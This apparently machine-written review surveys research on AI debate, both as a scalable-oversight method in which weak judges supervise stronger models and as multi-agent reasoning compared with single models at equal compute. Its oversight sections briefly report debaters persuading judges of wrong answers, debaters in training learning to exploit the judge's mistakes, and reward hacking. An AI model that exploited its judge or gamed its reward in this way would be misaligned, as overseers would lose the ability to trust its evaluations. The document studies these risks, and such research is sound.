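- Any evidence they reveal must be genuine. If nobody ever shows the judge the coin, there is no useful debate about whether it landed heads.
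- Training must bring the debaters close to the best possible play.
- The debate must settle. If every new statement still changes the judge's mind at the end, the result depends on who spoke last.

The original framework also assumed that the honest debater could take exponentially many steps, as Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) explain in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. In the prime-number example, Alice has to know the true count before she can defend it, and finding it may take an enormous calculation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed protocols in which the honest side can win with polynomially many steps, even against a dishonest side that uses exponentially many.

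The 2018 paper included one small experiment with pictures of handwritten digits. Both debaters could see the picture, but the judge, an image classifier, could not. One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing single pixels to the judge. When the judge saw six random pixels, it identified 59.4% of the digits. When the debaters chose the six pixels, it identified 88.9%, but this fell to 74.4% if the debater arguing for the false digit did not have to name that digit at the start.

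### Debaters who have read the story

Language models were not good enough to test the idea in ordinary language until several years later. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues gave two copies of GPT-4-Turbo a science-fiction story and a question about it with two possible answers. Each copy defended one answer for three rounds. The judge, a human or a model, saw the debate but not the story. The debaters could quote from the story, and software marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text.

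The researchers compared this with an unaided judge and with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for an assigned answer while the judge asks it questions. The assigned answer was right half the time, and the judge did not know when it was right.

| Judge | Unaided | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

These are large gains over the unaided model, which was guessing between two answers. Debate also became more useful as the debaters became more persuasive. Khan and colleagues had each debater write up to 32 versions of an argument and kept the one that another model judged most convincing. This helped debaters arguing for the right answer more than those arguing for the wrong one, so judges became more accurate. When consultants used the same method, judges became less accurate. The debate result is what Irving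 and colleagues had hoped for, although the experiment selected among arguments and did not train the debaters to win.

Much of the judges' accuracy depended on the verified quotations. Model judges became less accurate when Khan and colleagues removed the quotations and left only the debaters' arguments. Judges did much better with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together, so the arguments helped the debater with the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified evidence, that debater could invent a version of the story in which it was right. In 67% of the debates that human judges got wrong, the debater with the right answer had quoted the wrong passages, which was the most common problem.

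More debating did not help much either. Model judges did best after one or two rounds, and human judges were no more accurate when they could question the debaters.

### When the judge can see everything

An AI system will eventually know more than its supervisors even when both can see the same documents. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) therefore tested debate on nine sets of questions, only three of which came with an article hidden from the judge. Five others, including GSM8K, MMLU and the graduate-level science questions of GPQA, had no hidden material, and one used images that both the debaters and the judge could see. Gemini 1.5 Pro played both debaters, and four models served as judges. The paper mainly compared debate with the same judge answering directly, without seeing any hidden article.

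| Judge | Article hidden | Nothing hidden (text only) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Debate no better | Debate worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Debate better | Debate better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Debate better | No clear difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same as debaters) | Debate better | Debate worse |

Debate helped mainly when the debaters could read an article hidden from the judge, in which case it helped every judge except the weakest. On text questions with no hidden article, only GPT-3.5 improved, and the evidence was modest (p = 0.037; chance alone would produce a gap this large about 4% of the time). On the image questions, Gemini 1.5 Pro, the only judge that could see images, did about as well with debate as without it. Debate beat consultancy across all the tasks, but Kenton and colleagues point out that a consultant who is wrong half the time is easy to beat.

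Even on the questions with an article, debate was second best to letting the judge read the article and answer directly. This held for every judge, including Gemma 7B. Khan and colleagues had found the same thing, with model judges scoring 92.5% when they could read the story and 75.6% after a debate about it.

Kenton and colleagues also examined a more realistic case, in which one debater defends the answer it would have given anyway and its opponent defends the other. When the first debater was wrong, weak judges noticed much more often than they did with a consultant that had chosen its own answer. When it was right, they were somewhat more likely to reject its answer. This makes debate a sensible safeguard against confident errors, but it may not give the highest average accuracy, because the strong model was right most of the time.

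### Human judges with opinions of their own

People usually have a reason to prefer one answer on a public controversy, unlike readers of an unfamiliar story, and Irving and colleagues had worried that people would believe whatever they wanted to hear. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge factual claims about the disease. The participants recorded a first judgement, questioned two GPT-4o debaters over three rounds, and judged again. The debaters could cite source documents.

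Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and went from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. The sceptics gained about as much from debate as the others, seven percentage points, which is encouraging because it suggests that debate does not only confirm what people already think. However, they also improved with consultancy, and the difference between the two methods was not statistically significant for them. For the mainstream group, debate ended 15.2 points ahead, but about half of that gap came from consultancy making these judges less accurate. When Rahman and colleagues used models as judges, a plain model scored 69.8% after debate, about the same as the humans, and models imitating particular people scored 78.5%.

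In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues tested the idea again with a stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5, and gave it no documents hidden from the judge. The questions were about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as "mirror life" (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half the judges started with a false belief about the general topic. Debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy made no significant difference.

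This suggests that a gap in knowledge can serve the same purpose as a hidden text, at least for people, though the final figure is not high for a choice between two statements. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related questions that the debate had not covered, but the rise there, from 50.6% to 58.4%, had a p-value of 1.0, so it does not support that claim. Pooling several human judges looked more promising. When the group voted with weights, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

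Results with model judges were mixed. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after it read the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the fall was not quite statistically significant. Both models already answered most questions correctly without the debates, so the debaters had fewer errors to correct and more chances to mislead them.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) identifies more exactly when a model judge benefits from debate. In its experiments on code and logic problems, one model proposed an answer, a critic attacked it, and a weaker judge decided. Debate beat consultancy only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In the two pairings where debate failed, the critic and judge were about equally good at spotting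 wrong answers, and the judge did much less checking of its own once the critic had spoken. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single critique gave most of the benefit with fewer turns.

All these experiments use existing models without further training, whereas Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models. There are still few results from such training. Carro and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues in which training with a weaker model as judge improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. In another experiment, by Kenton and colleagues, debate training led to less "reward hacking" than ordinary training on feedback from an AI. Reward hacking is when a model earns a high score without doing what the score is supposed to measure.

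### Why this doesn't show that a judge improves answers

In an oversight experiment, the debaters have information that the judge lacks. A judge who hasn't read the story starts at 48% accuracy, and almost any method of passing on true facts from the story will improve on that. Debate is a fairly good method because each side exposes the other's omissions. But when several copies of one model work on a maths problem, they have all read the same problem, so they have no missing facts to pass on. A judge from the same model can benefit from the debate only if checking an answer is easier than solving the problem, or if a debater notices something that the judge would have missed.

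Khan's debates succeeded as oversight because they raised the model judges' accuracy by 28 points, but those judges were still much less accurate than a model that had read the story. Someone who only wants the right answer has to compare the judge's decision with the answer the best debater would have given alone.

In one case in Kenton and colleagues' study, Gemini 1.5 Pro judged debates between copies of itself with nothing hidden. This is the study's closest match to ordinary multi-agent debate. The model answered 84% of those questions correctly on its own and did worse with the debate. Kenton and colleagues set this case aside because it tells us little about supervising stronger systems, which is reasonable given their aim, but it is the relevant case for someone who wants better answers from a single model.

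It still isn't a fair test of every judged debate, because one debater always had to defend a wrong answer, even when both copies would have agreed on the right one. The judge then heard a persuasive argument against a correct answer that neither copy doubted. If the agents argued for their own answers, as Du's do, a judge would have to choose only when they disagreed. But assigning sides also helped the judge, because with two possible answers and a debater for each, one debater was always defending the right answer. Agents that choose their own answers might all be wrong.

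## The case for a single model given the same compute

A debate gives a model several attempts at a question and several chances to reconsider its answer. Sceptics argue that these extra attempts and revisions explain most of debate's gains, and that the same model working alone would do as well with the same compute. A single model can spend the extra compute on a longer prompt with worked examples, on sampling more answers and taking a vote, or on longer reasoning before it answers, none of which requires reading another agent's answer.

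Much of the early evidence for debate doesn't show whether it beats a single model given the same compute. Du and colleagues compared debate with voting but did not match the compute used by each, and many later papers compared debate only with a model that answered once.

### What a debate costs

To match a debate fairly, we need to know how many independent samples would cost the same. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, gives a formula. Suppose that $K$ agents debate for $T$ rounds, counting their first, independent answers as round 1. The prompt with the question has $c$ tokens and each answer has $\ell$ tokens. In every later round, each agent rereads the prompt and also reads the $K-1$ answers that the others wrote in the previous round. Dividing the total by the cost of one sample, $c+\ell$, gives

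$$k = KT + (T-1)K(K-1)\,r, \qquad r = \frac{\ell}{c+\ell}$$

Here $KT$ is the number of answers the agents write, and the rest is the cost of reading each other's answers.

A debate with five agents, three rounds, a 200-token prompt and 300-token answers uses 19,500 tokens. The 15 answers use 7,500 tokens, counting the prompt each time. In each of the two later rounds, every agent also receives the other four agents' answers, which adds 40 inputs of 300 tokens, or 12,000 tokens. A single sample uses 500 tokens, so the same total would allow a vote among 39 samples.

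The number changes with what the agents read and how we measure cost:

| Way of counting the cost | Samples for the same cost |
|---|---|
| Answers written, ignoring what the agents read | 15 |
| All tokens; agents read the others' last answers | 39 |
| All tokens; agents also read their own last answer | 45 |
| All tokens; agents read every answer so far | 60 |
| Price, if writing a token costs four times as much as reading one; agents read the others' last answers | 24 |

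On any of these counts, a vote among five samples is far too cheap to be an equal rival.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi ran a debate of this size with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and it used an average of 19,571 tokens per question. This was almost the same total as in the example, but a single sample used 874 tokens, so the debate used as many tokens as only about 22 samples. The formula gives 22 when answers make up a little under a fifth of a sample's tokens, compared with three fifths in the example.

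The exact number of samples matters less once there are many, because votes stop improving. With enough samples, a vote settles on the answer the model gives most often. If the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and its mistakes are all different, a large vote will almost always be right. If it gives the right answer 30% of the time and the same wrong answer 50% of the time, a large vote will almost always be wrong, and adding samples makes that more likely. Debate could still be worth the compute on questions of the second type, if discussion can lead the agents to abandon a common wrong answer.

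### The first sceptical comparisons

Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2023), in *Should we be going MAD?*, tested debate against methods that use less compute on seven sets of questions, three of them medical. They used GPT-3.5 and tried many settings for each method, such as different prompts and numbers of agents and rounds. The debate methods included the society of minds and Liang and colleagues' judged debate. The other methods included self-consistency and a simplified version of Medprompt, a method that shows the model worked examples, shuffles the question's answer options and combines several attempts.

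On MedQA, a set of questions from the US medical licensing exam, Medprompt scored 63% with its median setting. The society of minds scored 61%, self-consistency 60%, a single agent 59% and the judged debate 57%. No method was best on every dataset. Debate did not do particularly well on the datasets that needed more reasoning, although Smit and colleagues had expected it to.

They also tested how well settings carry over to new questions by using, for each dataset, the settings that had worked best on other datasets of the same kind. On the medical questions, every method except the judged debate beat a single agent, and self-consistency and Medprompt did best. On the other questions, a single agent beat every method except the judged debate and self-consistency. Self-consistency was therefore the safer choice for someone who didn't know which settings would suit the task.

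The society of minds ended with much higher accuracy than its first agent's opening answers. The judged debate ended with lower accuracy than its own first agent's opening answers, probably because the second agent had to oppose correct answers too. The two designs still had similar final scores. A debate can improve a lot on its opening answers without beating another method, so that improvement is a poor measure of whether the debate was worth running.

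Smit and colleagues concluded that debate is more sensitive to its settings and harder to tune, not that it is inherently worse. When they changed how strongly the prompt told the agents to agree, the judged debate improved enough to beat every non-debate method they had tried.

In another early comparison, *Rethinking the Bounds of LLM Reasoning* by Qineng Wang and colleagues (2024), a single agent with a strong prompt almost matched the best discussion method, according to Sajjadi Mohammadabadi. This suggests that some of debate's advantage came from comparing it with a badly prompted model. In *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) object that the single agent's prompts were specially designed for the comparison, which covered only three datasets.

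### Five debate methods on nine benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues ran their own, much broader comparison of five published debate methods on nine benchmarks, using four models: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. Each debate made about six model calls. They ran everything three times and compared each method with a single chain of thought in all 36 combinations of model and benchmark. They counted a result as a win or a loss only if it was statistically significant.

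Four of the five methods won in about 15% of the 36 combinations, and the judged debate by Liang and colleagues won in none. Many of the other results were ties. The debates did relatively well on mathematics and badly on programming. Changing the number of agents or rounds made little difference.

These are some of the results with GPT-4o-mini, as percentages:

| Benchmark | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Self-consistency | Society of minds | Judged debate |
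|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 65.3 | 80.7 | 82.1 | 74.7 | 75.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 58.1 | 62.8 | 66.3 | 62.8 | 60.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 79.5 | 82.9 | 83.8 | 80.7 | 68.1 |
| ARC-Challenge | 88.3 | 93.5 | 93.9 | 90.8 | 90.3 |
| AGIEval | 63.9 | 66.4 | 67.1 | 64.3 | 61.7 |
| GSM8K | 91.1 | 93.6 | 95.7 | 94.9 | 90.9 |
| MATH | 71.7 | 72.9 | 74.0 | 75.4 | 51.9 |
| HumanEval (code) | 66.7 | 78.1 | not run | 68.1 | 63.0 |
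| MBPP (code) | 58.1 | 62.3 | not run | 56.9 | 45.8 |

In Zhang and colleagues' results with this model, the society of minds beat chain of thought on GSM8K and MATH and tied it on MMLU-Pro, although they write that it did worse on all nine benchmarks. It also beat self-consistency on MATH, but self-consistency beat all five debate methods on five of the seven benchmarks where they ran it.

The "direct answer" column helps explain why earlier papers were more positive about debate. In most cases, debate beat a model that answered without writing out its reasoning. Zhang and colleagues replicated that result, but a single chain of thought gives much of the same gain for far less compute.

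Some of the losses are suspiciously large, however. On MMLU, the society of minds scored six points below a single chain of thought, which should not happen easily to a group that starts with several good ones. Zhang and colleagues used each method's published code, so the debaters may have started from worse prompts than the single model. The results measure how well these methods work as published, but they don't isolate the effect of discussion.

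Peer debate does better in other comparisons. In *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), Du's design beat both direct answers and chain of thought with most models and on most datasets, although designs that made the agents argue against each other often did worse than a single agent. But direct answers and chain of thought each get only one attempt. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) tested 23 small models in debates with three agents and three rounds, which produce nine answers. Debate beat one agent by 3.3 points on GSM8K, 6.6 on MMLU and 5.7 on CommonsenseQA, but it had no advantage over a vote among nine samples. The vote also used less compute, because the debaters had to read each other's answers.

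*Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026), however, reports a matched comparison in which debate did slightly better than voting on average, with many wins and losses on individual questions cancelling out.

### Can messages add information?

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, offer a theoretical reason to expect one model to do at least as well. Let $Y$ be the correct answer and $C$ everything in the single model's context, including its own earlier reasoning. In a multi-agent system, the agents pass messages $M$. If they produce these messages from $C$, perhaps with some randomness, then a standard result called the data processing inequality gives

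$$I(Y;C) \ge I(Y;M)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces our uncertainty about another. A summary of a document, for example, may omit a clue to the answer, but it can't contain a clue that wasn't in the document.

Tran and Kiela then turn this into a statement about errors. Let $P_e(X)$ be the lowest error rate that any predictor could achieve by looking only at $X$. Now take any method of answering from the messages. Someone with the full context could generate the same kind of messages from it and then apply that method, and would be right equally often. The best method that uses the full context therefore can't be worse than the best one that uses only the messages:

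$$P_e(C) \le P_e(M)$$

The proof is correct, but it needs three assumptions that limit what it tells us about debate.

- The messages must come from $C$ alone. If one agent can search the web, run code or read a document that the single model doesn't have, its messages can contain new information.
- The final answer must depend on the messages alone. In most debates, the agents can still read the question, so a bad message doesn't remove anything from their context.
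- The comparison is between ideal predictors. A real model may have all the information it needs and still get the answer wrong.

The last assumption is the most serious problem. In Du's gem problem, the agent that answered 225 had all the information it needed but did better after reading another agent's working. If the inequality ruled out such gains, it would also rule out gains from chain-of-thought prompting, because a model's reasoning adds no information to the question either. Writing out the reasoning helps because it gives the model more computation, which the inequality doesn't measure.

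Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that when every agent has the same evidence, the transcript of their debate adds no information about the answer. But he points out that we still need experiments to learn whether debate or self-consistency is more accurate for the same number of tokens.

Tran and Kiela also predict that a single model's advantage should shrink if it uses its context badly, and that a multi-agent system may then overtake it. They tested this by damaging a model's written reasoning before letting it answer. The multi-agent system was a pipeline in which a planner divided the question into steps and passed the results along.

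When Tran and Kiela replaced 30% of the reasoning with random tokens, the single model did better than the pipeline. At 70%, the pipeline was clearly ahead. Masking the text gave a similar result, but the single model kept a small lead when they deleted 70% of the text, and it stayed ahead at every level when they added irrelevant sentences. These results give the prediction some support, though few users will encounter reasoning that is 70% random. Tran and Kiela tested only the pipeline here, so we don't know whether a debate would have done as well.

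### Accuracy at each thinking budget

In their main experiment, Tran and Kiela gave one model and several multi-agent systems the same limit on thinking tokens. The limit covers the tokens a model uses for intermediate reasoning, but not prompts or final answers. This favours debate somewhat, because the tokens agents read from each other's answers don't count toward the limit.

The questions were "multi-hop", meaning the model must connect several facts to answer them. For instance, to find out where a film's director went to university, it must first identify the director. The questions came from FRAMES and from the part of MuSiQue that requires four such steps. The models were Qwen3-30B, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1.

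In the debate, two agents answered separately and then criticised and improved on each other's answers. A judge then picked one of the results. The two agents and the judge together had the same budget as the single model. The table gives average accuracy in percent for all four models, then separately for the two open-weight models and the two Gemini models.

| Thinking tokens | All: single | All: debate | Open: single | Open: debate | Gemini: single | Gemini: debate |
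|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 37.0 | 26.3 | 28.4 | 31.8 | 45.6 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 38.0 | 32.5 | 28.7 | 45.5 | 47.4 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 38.8 | 34.2 | 29.1 | 49.4 | 48.4 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 40.3 | 34.8 | 31.1 | 49.5 | 49.6 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 42.0 | 35.1 | 32.1 | 50.2 | 51.9 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 42.0 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 50.1 | 51.8 |

With a limit of 100 tokens, debate led by eight points. Tran and Kiela discount this result because the limit cut the reasoning off before it could be useful. At 500 tokens and above, the single model led by 0.6 to 3.0 points on average.

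That average combines models with different results. With the open-weight models, a single model scored at least three points higher than debate at every budget from 500 tokens up. With Gemini, debate was slightly ahead at most budgets, including the two largest. On MuSiQue, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher with debate than alone at all six budgets (47.0% versus 41.9% at 5,000 tokens).

Google doesn't strictly enforce Gemini's thinking budget, which is one reason to distrust the Gemini results. Tran and Kiela estimated the length of Gemini's visible reasoning. With a nominal budget of 100 tokens on MuSiQue, Flash produced about 180 tokens of visible reasoning alone and about 730 across a debate. Part of debate's advantage may therefore come from extra thinking. To get the single model to think more, Tran and Kiela asked it to look for ambiguities and compare several interpretations before answering.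 With that prompt, Flash alone beat the debate on MuSiQue at every budget. Pro also improved, but debate stayed ahead at all but one budget, where the two were practically equal.

In the open-weight experiments, the models didn't have to use all the tokens they were allowed, and the single model often stopped early. On FRAMES with a limit of 10,000 tokens, Qwen scored 26.3% alone using about 1,300 tokens, and 24.0% in a debate using about 4,100. This makes the single model look even more efficient, but it also means that the two methods had equal limits, not equal compute. The single model could have used its leftover tokens to sample more answers and vote. Tran and Kiela did test several independent answers, but they had a judge choose among them instead of taking a majority vote.

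In Tran and Kiela's debate, the prompts told the agents to reason privately and output only a final answer, so the agents couldn't see each other's reasoning. Du's agents read each other's full working. Tran and Kiela's results are therefore good evidence against splitting a limited budget among agents that exchange only answers, but weaker evidence against debates in which agents exchange arguments.

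### Extra samples, extra thinking and coordination

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tries to separate the possible sources of a multi-agent system's gain. In the case of a debate with $K$ agents whose tokens would pay for $k$ independent samples, the difference from a single answer is

$$p_{\text{debate}} - p_1 = \big[v_K - p_1\big] + \big[v_k - v_K\big] + \big[p_{\text{debate}} - v_k\big]$$

where $p_1$ is the accuracy of one answer and $v_n$ is the accuracy of a vote among $n$ samples. A vote among the agents' first answers accounts for $v_K - p_1$, and the additional samples that the debate could have paid for account for $v_k - v_K$. Only $p_{\text{debate}} - v_k$ remains as a gain from coordination, and it can be negative. In Choi and colleagues' experiments, for example, debate was 4.5 points better than a single answer but 3.1 points worse than a five-sample vote.

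The equation leaves out longer reasoning, which Sajjadi Mohammadabadi treats as another no-communication alternative to debate. His experiment could not test it properly because it used the small Llama 3.1 model, which has no thinking mode. The experiment's "more thinking" version used slightly fewer tokens than an ordinary answer.

He also applied this approach to nine published studies, which covered several kinds of multi-agent system besides debate. The multi-agent system beat a single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of those it did not beat a baseline that used several samples. Across all comparisons with a sampled or budget-matched baseline, the multi-agent systems scored 4.2 points lower on average.

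We shouldn't read that figure as the average effect of using several agents, because six of the nine studies were sceptical audits and Zhang and colleagues supplied 180 of the 516 configurations. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also says that the studies are not a random sample. In Tran and Kiela's study, the multi-agent systems averaged only 0.7 points below the single model. Without their step-by-step pipeline, the average was 0.2 points above, although that includes the 100-token results.

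His controlled experiment is more useful for judging debate itself. Five copies of Llama 3.1 debated 250 MMLU-Pro questions over three rounds and got 56.7% right. A vote among 16 samples scored about 1.5 points higher and used fewer tokens (13,982 against 19,571). The confidence interval for the difference ranged from debate being 6.5 points worse to 3.5 points better, so the two may be equally accurate. Extending the vote to 24 samples, enough to match the debate's full token use, widened the gap to 2.6 points.

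In another version, the agents read messages from debates about different questions, adjusted to the same length. They still got 55.0% right, so the content of the messages added at most a little in this experiment. This is evidence against the idea that agents correct one another by checking each other's working, although an 8-billion-parameter model may be too weak to do much checking.

Communication should matter more when no agent has all the evidence. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi created problems in which five agents chose among four candidates. The evidence that all the agents saw favoured the wrong candidate, but each agent also saw part of the evidence for the right one. They could solve the problem only by sharing what they knew.

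| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Debate with split evidence | 18.2% |
| Vote with split evidence, similar token cost | 1.0% |
| Debate with irrelevant messages | 24.8% |
| Random choice | 25.0% |
| One model with all the evidence | 92.5% |

Debate easily beat the vote, but it did worse than guessing. All the agents mentioned all their private evidence in only 6% of cases. The debate used 23,604 tokens, while the single model that saw all the evidence used 777. These results are a strong argument for giving all the evidence to one model unless that is impossible, for instance because different organisations hold different parts of it.

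### Budgets at which several agents win

In *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026) give the best reply to the sceptics of debate. They point out that earlier comparisons at matched compute tested only one or two sizes of debate. A badly chosen debate may lose to self-consistency when a better one using the same compute would win. They therefore tested 34 configurations of four methods, using up to about 20 times the compute of a single chain of thought.

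One of the methods was "mixture of agents", which resembles a hub design. Several agents answer, the next layer of agents reads those answers and writes new ones, and after a few layers a final agent combines them. Here, all the agents used the same model. The best results on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 were:

| Method | Best configuration | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
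| One chain of thought | one answer | 64.3% |
| Self-consistency | 10 samples | 68.7% |
| Debate | 4 agents, 2 rounds | 70.0% |
| Mixture of agents | 5 agents, 4 layers | 71.4% |

In tests by Wunderlich and colleagues, self-consistency stopped improving at about ten samples, while mixture of agents kept improving up to the largest size tested. Debate stopped improving at about four agents, and adding rounds didn't help. They recommend self-consistency for budgets up to about three times the compute of one chain of thought, and mixture of agents above that. Even their positive results therefore favour a vote when there is only enough compute for a few extra answers.

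Debate leads self-consistency by only 1.3 points, and with 1,000 questions, each accuracy has a margin of error of almost three points. The table also compares the best configuration of each method, which slightly favors debate because it has two settings to vary and self-consistency has one. Wunderlich and colleagues fairly reply that the pattern persists across similar configurations, but the evidence is stronger for mixture of agents than for debate.

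The result also depends on how they measured compute. They estimated running time on a particular set of chips instead of counting tokens. A model can process a whole prompt at once, but it writes one token at a time and has to load its weights from memory for each one. For the larger Llama, their formulas imply that writing a token takes about 12 times as long as reading one. By this measure, the earlier example with five agents and three rounds uses as much compute as 18 samples instead of 39, so debate looks better when reading is much faster than writing. Running time is a reasonable measure for someone who runs their own hardware, but the provider's prices are a better one for someone paying a provider.

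This difference in measurement can't explain all the disagreement with Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, who found mixture of agents 7.2 points worse than a vote with the same number of tokens. He used the 8-billion-parameter Llama on the same benchmark. The larger model may be better at combining answers, but nobody has tested both models with both measures of compute.

Wunderlich and colleagues also found that a larger model can be a better use of compute than any of these methods. No configuration using the 8-billion-parameter Llama reached 53% on MMLU-Pro, even though the largest ones used more compute than a single answer from the 70-billion-parameter version, which scored 64.3%. They tested only models without built-in extended reasoning, so we can't tell from their results whether several agents would still beat one model using the same compute to think for longer.

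### Feedback on research papers

Most of these experiments use questions with short, known answers, which suits voting. Debate might have more to offer on open-ended work, where a group can notice more problems than one reader. *Does Multi-Agent Debate Improve AI Feedback on Research Papers?* (Havranek and Irsova, 2026) tested this with the researchers who wrote 44 economics meta-analyses, which combine the results of earlier studies. Havranek and Irsova registered their plan in advance.

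Each author ranked three AI reports on their own paper by how useful they were for improving it, without knowing which system wrote each one. A frontier model wrote one report in a single pass. The other two came from multi-agent debate tools that Havranek and Irsova had built and expected to rank higher. All three reports used the same template and were about the same length.

On average, the authors ranked the single pass 0.66 places above one debate tool (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 1.00) and 0.57 places above the other (0.16 to 0.95). The second tool had used roughly 30 times as many tokens. Losing to a single attempt is a worse result for debate than losing to a vote given the same compute.

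The study measured how useful the reports seemed to people who had already finished their papers, not whether the reports led to better research. It covered only two tools and one field, so other debates might do better. The ranking also depended heavily on who judged. When Havranek and Irsova asked Gemini to rank the reports in the authors' place, it gave first place to the tool that had used 30 times as many tokens. If they had relied on an AI judge, as many evaluations of open-ended work do, they would have concluded that the extra compute was worth it.

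## Does a judge help? The direct comparisons

Three papers compare centralised and decentralised debate on the same questions. Their results seem to conflict, mostly because the central agent had a different job in each paper. Yao and colleagues found that debates with a judge were more accurate in every comparison they ran. Choi and colleagues found that a central agent lowered accuracy by about eight points. Lin and colleagues found that two teams solved more problems by debating than by letting a judge pick one of their solutions.

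### Adding a judge to a peer debate

Yao and colleagues took their two designs from Du's society of minds and Liang's judged debate. To make the comparison fairer, they gave the debaters the same prompts in both designs, so no agent had to defend an assigned side. Two or three agents answered a question and then debated for five rounds, keeping each explanation under 100 words. In the judged version, a judge read the debate and had to pick one debater's answer.

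The debaters ran on Qwen3-32B, Llama 3.3-70B or a mixture of the two, and the judge was always Qwen3-32B. The test used 1,000 MMLU Pro questions and the full CommonsenseQA validation set. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with the "disagreement collapse rate" in brackets, also as a percentage (lower is better).

| Debaters | MMLU Pro: one agent | MMLU Pro: peers | MMLU Pro: judge | CommonsenseQA: one agent | CommonsenseQA: peers | CommonsenseQA: judge |
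|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 Qwen | 66.5 | 66.6 (63) | 71.1 (46) | 85.5 | 83.6 (82) | 86.7 (41) |
| 2 Llama | 62.9 | 62.0 (62) | 65.6 (37) | 85.0 | 83.7 (86) | 85.3 (41) |
| Qwen, Llama | 66.5 | 65.8 (55) | 72.3 (42) | 85.5 | 81.0 (80) | 86.5 (36) |
| 3 Qwen | 66.5 | 72.1 (32) | 72.8 (36) | 85.5 | 85.6 (43) | 86.1 (50) |
| 3 Llama | 62.9 | 65.2 (37) | 66.3 (31) | 85.0 | 84.5 (49) | 85.4 (39) |
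| 2 Qwen, 1 Llama | 66.5 | 73.0 (27) | 74.2 (37) | 85.5 | 85.9 (43) | 86.7 (59) |
| 1 Qwen, 2 Llama | 66.5 | 70.4 (33) | 72.3 (51) | 85.5 | 84.9 (52) | 86.4 (50) |

For mixed groups, the "one agent" column gives the better model's score. The judged debates did best in every row. With two debaters, they led by an average of 4.9 points on MMLU Pro and 3.4 on CommonsenseQA. With three, the lead shrank to 1.2 and 0.9 points.

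### What counts as a collapse

The collapse rate covers debates that start with the agents disagreeing and at least one of them right. It is the share of these debates that don't end with the right answer:

$$\mathrm{DCR} = \frac{\left|PD_0 \cap \left(NA_{\text{final}} \cup ND_{\text{final}} \cup PD_{\text{final}}\right)\right|}{\left|PD_0\right|}$$

$PD_0$ is the set of debates that start with the agents disagreeing and at least one of them right. A debate in this set fails if it ends with all the agents agreeing on a wrong answer ($NA$), disagreeing and all wrong ($ND$), or still disagreeing with at least one right ($PD$).

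If two peers finish with different answers, the debate counts as a collapse even when one of them is right. A judged debate can't end this way because the judge always picks an answer, so some of the improvement with a judge is automatic. If two agents disagree and one is right, a judge who picked at random would fail half the time. With two debaters, the real judge's collapse rates were between 36% and 46%, only a little better than chance.

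The same problem seems to affect the accuracy scores. With two Qwen debaters, the peers got 666 of the 1,000 MMLU Pro questions right and the judged version got 711, a difference of 45. The judge's collapse rate was 45.78%, which is what it would be (38/83) if the judge ruled on 83 debates in which one agent was right and picked the right answer in 45 of them. Those 45 correct rulings would account for the whole improvement.

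The table shows the same calculation for the other groups on MMLU Pro. A debate is "undecided" if it ended with no majority but with the right answer among those proposed.

| Debaters | Extra questions right with a judge | Undecided debates | Judge picked the right answer | Expected from a random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 Qwen | 45 | 83 | 45 | 41.5 |
| 2 Llama | 36 | 57 | 36 | 28.5 |
| Qwen, Llama | 65 | 113 | 66 | 56.5 |
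| 3 Qwen | 7 | 11 | 7 | 3.7 |
| 3 Llama | 11 | 16 | 11 | 5.3 |
| 2 Qwen, 1 Llama | 12 | 19 | 12 | 6.3 |
| 1 Qwen, 2 Llama | 19 | 39 | 19 | 13.0 |

Yao and colleagues don't describe their scoring this way, so the last three columns are inferred from their published rates. But the fit is too close to be a coincidence. The judge's correct rulings match the improvement exactly in six of the seven rows and differ by one question in the other. The CommonsenseQA results, on 1,221 questions, match to within two questions.

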